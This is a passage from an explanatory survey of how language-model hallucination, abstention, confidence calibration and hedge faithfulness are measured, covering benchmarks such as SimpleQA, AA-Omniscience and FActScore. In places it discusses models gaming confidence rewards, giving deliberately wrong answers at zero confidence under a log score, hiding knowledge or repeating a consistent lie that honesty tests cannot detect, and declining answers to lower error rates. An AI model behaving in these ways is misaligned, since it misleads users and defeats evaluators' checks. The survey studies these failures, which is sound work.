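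Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that American and Indian entrance exams have used. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model can estimate its chance of being right perfectly and still lose points, because its threshold for answering may differ from the one the examiner intended.

They tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The scores below come from questions that did not mention any penalty.

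| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. When the questions included the scoring rubric, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

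With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, which suggests that they were overconfident in their answers.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A test that states one measures whether a model can follow a given penalty for errors, but in ordinary use the model has to work out how much a mistake would matter. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. The researchers also call their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) deliberately simple. An answer such as "I would guess 1912, but check" does not fit well into any of them.

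### A benchmark that charges for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, apply the penalty on a large scale in *AA-Omniscience*. The original benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software, and each requires a short, exact answer. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

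A language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* abstentions, the index is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

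The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will score lower because it follows the instructions too strictly.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no model came close to declining everything, since the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

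Scores have risen a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for a version launched in October 2026. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, and the real improvement is probably larger than the change in scores. Models do about equally well on the published and unpublished questions, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the published ones.

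Kalai and colleagues argued that separate hallucination tests would achieve little unless the main scores changed too. That has begun to happen. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's headline index of model intelligence. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%, so errors now count in the headline figure.

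### What "hallucination rate" means

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 10% if we divide the wrong answers by all 100 questions, 17% if we divide by the 60 it attempted, and 20% if we divide by the 50 it did not get right. OpenAI uses the 10% version. Jackson and colleagues use the 20% version, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), where *p* is the number of partially correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers, and *a* the number of abstentions.

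The definitions can rank models differently. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 below are derived from its accuracy and index, which imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Another 9% were abstentions or partially correct answers, which the table counts together.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
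| Invented example | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 12% | 13% | 57% |

The rows show how much the denominator matters, but they do not form a ranking, because the two OpenAI models took a different test from Claude Fable 5.2. When they answer, Claude Fable 5.2 is wrong about one time in eight and gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong more than half the time. Yet on the measure that Artificial Analysis uses, Claude Fable 5.2 has the higher rate, at 57% compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

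Dividing by all the questions rewards abstaining, since a model can lower the rate just by answering less. Dividing by the attempts shows how far a user can trust an answer, but not how often the model gives one. The third rate is meant to show what a model does when it does not know the answer, but it can rise as the model learns more. If the invented model learned the answers to 10 of the questions on which it had abstained, it would have 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 20% to 25%, even though it had made no new mistakes.

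Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rates, 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, and its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. However little a model knows, it can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong. Declining those questions is a virtue, but the rate alone doesn't show a user how much the model knows.

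### When should a model have abstained?

Artificial Analysis describes its hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing". But grading establishes only that an answer was wrong, not that the model should have abstained. A well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions should answer all of them under any threshold below 90%, and it will get about 10 wrong. Its hallucination rate is still 100%, because it never abstains and so every question it fails to get right counts as an error.

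To judge whether a model should have abstained, a scorer needs some idea of what the model knew. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the model's earlier answers and its training data, or have written questions whose answers the model could not know.

*Alignment for Honesty* took the first approach in 2023. It compares a model's answers before and after training the model to admit ignorance, and counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training. *Over-conservativeness* is the share of known questions that the model now declines. *Prudence* is the share that it now declines out of the questions it did not answer correctly either before or after training. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness.

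Suppose a model used to get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. After training, it declines 6 of the 60, so its over-conservativeness is 10%. Of the 40, it now gets 4 right and 12 wrong and declines 24. It therefore declines 24 of the 36 it still doesn't get right, so its prudence is 67%. Its honesty score is the average of 67% and 90% (100% minus its over-conservativeness), or about 78%. A model that declines every question scores 50%, the same as one that never declines, so a model can't get a high score just by declining everything.

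The method assumes that the earlier answers show what the model knows. A lucky guess counts as knowledge. If the model knew an answer but withheld it or stated something false, the question counts as unknown, and a later "I don't know" earns credit for honesty. The score therefore cannot detect a model that consistently hides what it knows.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, used a model's training data to decide when it should say "I don't know". They chose Pythia, whose training data are public, and took trivia questions from an existing set. For each question, they searched the data for documents containing the answer and the question's key terms, and asked another language model whether a document gave enough information to answer the question. If the first search failed, they tried a second one based on similarity of meaning. Pythia should say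 "I don't know" only if no document was sufficient.

An earlier test classed a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found the necessary information in the training data for 94.7% of the questions it would have classed that way, so by this standard the test misclassified most of them. But the same share of all the questions in their own test set, 10,672 of 11,266, are answerable. For Pythia, then, the earlier criterion seems to have been no better than chance at picking out questions that the training data could not answer.

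Finding a document shows what a model could have learned, which may be far more than it did learn. Pythia's training data contain 207 billion tokens, and models often fail to retain facts that appear only a few times. If a fact appeared once in training and Pythia did not retain it, "I don't know" is an honest reply, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. The labels are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with the judging model on 82.8% of the documents they checked. The first search looked at up to 100 documents per question, so a single mistaken "yes" could make a question count as answerable.

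Telling Pythia to admit ignorance did not work well. Only 30% of the answers it gave were correct, and it rarely declined questions outside its training data. It assigned nearly the same probabilities to its answers whether or not the data contained the information, so those probabilities were little help in identifying which questions it should decline. Outsiders cannot repeat this test on most leading models because the developers do not publish the training data.

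The third approach is to write questions whose answers the model should not have. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built 3,000 such questions. A quarter ask about people, places and other things the researchers invented, a quarter about events after the model's training ended, and a quarter about true but very obscure facts. The rest supply a document with the answer blacked out. The researchers score only what the model writes and make no claim about what goes on inside it.

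The Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines three measures: the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges (weighted 30%), the share on which it avoids a flat false statement (45%), and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a flat answer (25%). The 14 models in the main analysis scored between 0.31, for GPT-4o mini, and 0.81, for Claude 5 Sonnet. When the researchers restored the missing value to the document, most of the models could extract it, so the low scores do not come from poor reading.

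Under these weights, an abstention earns 0.75 of a point because it counts towards both of the first two numbers, while an unhedged, correct answer earns 0.45 because it counts only towards the second. Calibration aside, a model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores higher by saying that it doesn't. This matters because the models evidently knew some of the facts that the test assumed they wouldn't, giving unhedged, correct answers to 23.6% of the obscure questions. Şenol and colleagues describe the weights as their own judgement of how serious different errors are, and they report the three numbers separately. They also found that their automatic labels exaggerated the differences between models, compared with the labels that people gave to a sample of the answers.

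The assumption is safest for the invented people and places, since there is nothing to know about them. But a model could do well on those questions by learning to answer "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar, and it might still make up answers about real people.

### Fewer abstentions, more errors

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the report on testing that accompanied the model, describes a typical trade-off. On closed-book factual questions, which a model must answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It therefore scores better than Mythos 5 on accuracy but worse on a count of errors.

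A penalty makes the comparison more precise. If the newer model gives *R* more right answers and *W* more wrong ones, it scores higher only if *R* is greater than *LW*. With *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), this is the same as requiring that

*R*/(*R* + *W*) > *t*.

A model that answers more questions scores higher only if the share of right answers among the additional ones exceeds the threshold. In data from Şenol and colleagues, Claude 5 Sonnet gave flat, correct answers to 10.3% of the questions and flat, wrong ones to 16.0%, compared with 2.7% and 11.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Sonnet therefore gave 7.6 percentage points more right answers and 4.9 more wrong ones, so about 61% of its additional answers were right. Sonnet scores higher at a threshold of 50%, and Haiku scores higher at 75%.

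Which model to prefer depends on how harmful errors are, but that doesn't settle which is more honest. Mythos 5.1's additional errors are honest mistakes if it states only what it takes to be true, but some are not if it presents hunches as facts. The more cautious model isn't necessarily more honest either, because "I don't know" is a false statement if the model does know.

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature* suggests one way to investigate this. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when the prompt did not mention scoring, and 46% when the prompt said that abstaining would earn nothing. Its scores imply that it declined about a third of the questions under the first prompt. If all the additional correct answers came from those questions, it could answer roughly 27% of them correctly. Most of its abstentions were therefore reasonable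 at a threshold of 50%, although it had some idea of the answer more often than they suggested.

Asking the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers would show whether a model becomes more selective about answering as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough to justify the risk. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The test still requires an answer key, and it would not expose a model that pretended not to know something at every penalty level.

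## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A model that can only answer or abstain cannot report that it is 60% sure. If it states its confidence with each answer, users can decide how far to rely on that answer, and an examiner can check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. Good calibration is limited evidence of honesty, because the confidence a model states may not be the confidence it has.

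### Probabilities, numbers and hedges

Researchers use "confidence" for three things: the probability the model assigns to its words, a number it writes ("I'm 80% sure"), and the strength of hedges such as "probably" or "I think".

The network's probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. The examiner takes the probability of each option letter as the next token and rescales these to add up to 1. In free text, the probability of one answer is spread over its many wordings, so a model with 90% confidence that Barack Obama was born in 1961 might give no single wording more than 30%. Some researchers average the answer's token probabilities instead, but Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, conclude that this average reflects the text's fluency rather than the model's confidence in the answer.

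Two other methods come closer. The first is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Semantic entropy develops this method further. The second, which Kadavath and colleagues called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those two words.

An examiner can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number. If the chatbot hedges instead, a person or another model also has to judge how sure a phrase like "I think" sounds. The model generates both numbers and hedges as text, so they are not guaranteed to match the network's probabilities. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), who test stated numbers in *ConfidenceBench*, acknowledge that the numbers may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the question.

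### Two ways to score calibration

*Expected calibration error* compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The examiner sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

Σ (*n*ᵇ / *N*) × |accuracyᵇ − confidenceᵇ|,

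where *n*ᵇ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total.

The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately. It is the average of

(*q* − *y*)²,

where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.10. Under the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the first group averages 0.25. The second group averages 0.24, so the overall score is 0.245. The table compares this with two other ways of reporting confidence in the same 200 answers.

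| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first group, 60% for the second | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 70% for the first group, 60% for the second | 0 | 0.225 |

Stating 65% confidence for every answer improves both scores, because 130 of the 200 answers are right, but it no longer tells a user which answers are more likely to be right. In the last row, the two groups of answers still get different confidences, and each now matches the group's accuracy. This improves the Brier score only slightly over stating 65% every time, because the two groups hardly differ in accuracy, and it does not improve the calibration error at all.

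Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that says "65%" every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect score is 1. The model in the first row scores about 0.55.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, matters if a developer wants the model to withhold its errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC, a measure of discrimination, of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They report that published AUROC figures for factual questions mostly fall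 between 0.70 and 0.85, and that even at 0.85 the model would withhold about 28% of its right answers.

The calibration error also depends on the bins, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, and an equal number given with 60% confidence are right 90% of the time. With narrow bins, the calibration error is 0.30. With one bin for everything above 50%, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out and the error is zero.

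The Brier score does not require bins. It is a *proper scoring rule*, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to being right. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, it penalizes both overstated and understated confidence.

### How training affects confidence

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy reasonably well. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence on mathematics questions. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues asked models for their confidence, without access to the models' probabilities. According to a review by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Xiong's team found that the stated numbers were often too high, though more capable models tended to do better.

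Training on human preferences is one likely cause of overconfidence. Terranova and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in this training give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Yona and colleagues describe growing evidence that pretrained models contain well-calibrated signals of uncertainty, which later training degrades. But the effect depends on which kind of confidence is measured. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that, after this later training, the number a model states can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its token probabilities.

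Terranova and colleagues tested this in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some trained to follow instructions and some not. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Instruction training generally made the internal measures better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated numbers and hedges, but the probabilities of the option letters were still the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among ten sampled answers, hedges, and stated numbers.

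The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five. Both numbers and hedges sometimes put the model's chosen answer below 25%. That is incoherent if the model chose the answer it thought most likely, because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

Terranova and colleagues then repeated part of the test without the answer options, on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedges. Both figures are very poor, so the success of internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions does not extend to free-text answers.

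### How well calibrated are recent models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and ran the test three times. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning and a quarter precise arithmetic. Another quarter asked for specific words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest were meant to be unknowable, for example the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

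Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the average score for guessing at random among four options and always giving 25% confidence. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually gave 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, so either the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended or the models had relevant information that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

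These Brier scores reflect both calibration and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating that average every time, but actually scored 0.105. The tester therefore seems to have been much better than Gemini at recognising which answers were right, although their Brier scores are almost the same.

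*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models working as agents, so its results do not depend on memory alone. With clean evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers at 90% confidence or more. Its stated confidence in these averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With buried evidence, it gave 118 of 123 answers at that level, and a user who checked only the other five would have missed 22 of its 26 errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

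### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does nothing to discourage confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty, so that the reward became

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

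This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's actual chance of being right.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises a wrong answer by −ln(1 − *q*) and a right one by −ln *q*. An honest guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns zero. Training with this penalty could therefore teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with perfectly calibrated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models do game some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

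Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with paragraphs of text. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on six other question sets, including SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
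|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In the second row, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% on both tests, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. The model's AUROC of 0.50 also suggests that its stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier penalty, the AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other test, and accuracy barely fell. But the calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on HotpotQA, so a model that has learned how often it is right on one kind of question may still misjudge how often it is right on others.

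### Misreported doubt and mistaken certainty

Stated confidence can fail to match accuracy for two reasons. The model may misreport its own uncertainty, which is a failure of honesty, or its internal confidence may not fit the world, which is a failure of accuracy. Suppose that a model's answers to some set of questions are right 60% of the time:

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Matches accuracy? | Matches internal confidence? |
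|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 95% | No | No |
| 95% | 95% | No | Yes |
| 95% | 60% | Yes | No |

The model in the second row states more confidence than it has. The model in the third row reports its confidence accurately but is overconfident, and Yona and colleagues call errors of this kind "honest mistakes". Both models get the same score on a calibration test. The model in the last row gets a perfect score because its stated confidence happens to match how often it is right, even though that is much lower than its actual confidence.

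A developer could produce that last case accidentally by training a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy without changing its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make a model's wording reflect its own uncertainty less accurately. A lower calibration error doesn't show whether Damani and colleagues' training improved the model's self-assessment or only its choice of numbers.

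Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy also requires ground truth. Calibration error and the Brier score both depend on which answers are right, so errors in the answer key affect them. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, as OpenAI estimated, a model that answers every question correctly with 100% stated confidence will look about three percentage points overconfident. Checking whether stated confidence matches internal confidence requires a way to measure internal confidence, but no answer key.

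### Do hedges reflect the model's own uncertainty?

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a way to measure how closely the wording of a model's answer matches the model's confidence in it. The method splits the answer into assertions and scores each for decisiveness and confidence. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion judging only by its wording. *Confidence* is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. The answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its assertions.

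In their example, an answer states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". If the model never contradicts the first assertion in further answers, the gap for that assertion is zero. If it contradicts the second in 10% of them, its confidence is 0.9, and if the hedge conveys a confidence of 0.5, the gap is 0.4. The average gap is then 0.2 and the faithfulness 0.8. The answer loses points for an unnecessary hedge, even though both assertions are true.

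A model that is nearly always confident could score well by never hedging, so the researchers averaged faithfulness evenly across levels of confidence. On this scale, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because they expressed no uncertainty even when their further answers disagreed. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two datasets, but the models still often hedged when their answers were consistent and didn't hedge when their answers were inconsistent.

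Later work has improved the scores. *MetaFaith* used prompts that told a model to reflect on its confidence, which raised faithfulness by up to 61%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trained models to add hedges that matched their uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for giving each sentence a confidence number that matched how consistently they repeated its content. Good attempts counted for more if the model also accurately predicted how faithful its numbers were. A second model then turned the numbers into hedges.

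On a revised version of the 2024 scale, this training raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 0.60 to 0.84 for numerical confidence and to 0.82 for the resulting hedges. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts intended to help them. The trained Llama model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, against 69% for GPT-5, but it expressed more accurately how settled its answers were.

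These scores are based on what people take hedges to mean. A model might use "perhaps" differently, but a user could still learn to interpret it if the model was consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence on one set of questions and used that average to predict its confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. A user who had learned what "probably" indicated in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could not safely apply that to another kind.

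Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from counting unhedged sentences as one of the expressions. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. The model distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but it did not rank the different hedges consistently.

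### Which internal confidence?

All these results depend on how researchers measure internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures on the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering. One combines token probabilities with the network's internal activity, another uses token probabilities alone, and the third checks whether the model writes a consistent step when it is run again.

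On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning of the model QwQ-32B had an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the measure, so its wording was either far too cautious for that confidence or close to matching it. The measures may disagree partly because of their scales. The token-only measure is not a probability, so the researchers divided it by eight and capped it at 1 to make it comparable. The model answered only 11% of the questions correctly, so its reasoning may have sounded much too confident for its accuracy even if it understated the model's internal confidence.

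Agreement among repeated answers has another weakness as a test of honesty, because it measures what the model would say again, not what it believes. Yona and colleagues accept this, and take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The method can expose a model that sounds certain when its answers vary. But a model that has learned to tell the same lie every time would also count as confident, and it would earn a perfect score for faithfulness if it stated the lie without a hedge.

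### What readers think the model knows

Even wording that accurately reflects a model's confidence helps only if readers interpret it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants could not see the model's probabilities, and most of the questions were hard enough that they had to rely on the explanation.

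| Model | Type of question | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations did not convey it. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The models are old now, but the comparison shows that what a network's probabilities reveal can differ from what its text reveals.

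In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Readers trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a hedge. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore seem more certain by writing more, without making a stronger claim, and a score based only on hedges will not reflect this.

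The researchers then kept only the responses to explanations whose hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants judged the model's answers more accurately, which suggests that honest hedges would help. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could recognise a doubtful answer more easily, but mostly lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one.

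People also disagree about what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence a phrase might express. The ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average. Phrases meant to convey very low confidence sounded surer to Italian and Hindi speakers than to most others, and phrases meant to convey high confidence sounded less sure to Japanese speakers. Some of this variation may come from the phrases, which GPT-5 mini generated. Still, turning "probably" into a single number, as many tests do, hides a good deal of disagreement about how much confidence the model expressed.

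### One confidence for many claims

A biography or a piece of medical advice may contain dozens of claims, so a single "90% sure" could refer to each claim or to the whole text. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of being right, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by attaching a confidence to each sentence, but a sentence can still contain several claims. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" could be right about the prizes and wrong about the birthplace, and a model can't give a different confidence for each claim with a single number.

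Averaging also hides isolated failures. Suppose an answer makes 20 assertions, and 19 of them express the same confidence the model has internally, but the other states a drug dosage without hedging when the model's internal confidence in it is only 0.2. By the 2024 definition, the answer's faithfulness is 1 − 0.8/20, or 0.96. To check whether the model's confidence in each assertion also matches the facts, an examiner must separate the claims and establish whether each one is true, and free-form answers rarely come with an answer key.

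## How are long, free-form answers checked for truth?

When there is no answer key, researchers check a long answer by breaking it into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and looking for evidence on each claim in a source such as Wikipedia or a web search. This source replaces the missing ground truth, so the score depends on what the source contains as well as on what the model wrote.

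In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known versions of this method. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT put 4.4 facts into a sentence on average. About 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have hidden the mixture.

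### Splitting an answer into claims

One biography of Mary I of England contained the sentence "Her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeded their father in 1547". This sentence makes at least two claims, that Edward VI was her half-brother and that he succeeded their father in 1547. A checker who sees only one of these claims doesn't know who "her" or "their father" refers to, so the claims have to be rewritten as "Edward VI was the half-brother of Mary I of England" and "Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII in 1547".

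Methods differ in how they extract claims from an answer. For FActScore, InstructGPT generated a list of claims and people revised it. LongFact, a 2024 benchmark of prompts that call for long answers, came with an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE extracts claims, replaces vague references and drops claims irrelevant to the question, each in a separate step. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a method that extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. It uses the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a good claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it.

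The resulting list is not very stable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The score also depends on how finely the extractor divides the text. If an answer contains four true claims and one false one, it scores 80%. If the extractor splits each true claim in two and leaves the false one whole, the same answer scores 89%, or eight out of nine.

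### Finding evidence

In the original FActScore study, people checked each claim in model-written biographies against English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88–96% of the claims, depending on which system wrote it.

An automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to check whether they support the claim. Accurate scoring depends on these passages. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without them, it gave InstructGPT a score of 82%, while the human labels gave 42.5%. With the passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 48%.

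SAFE searches the web, so it can check subjects that have no encyclopedia article. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and writes another query based on them. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. It never opens the pages, so SAFE may reject a true claim if the relevant passage is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if an extract is ambiguous.

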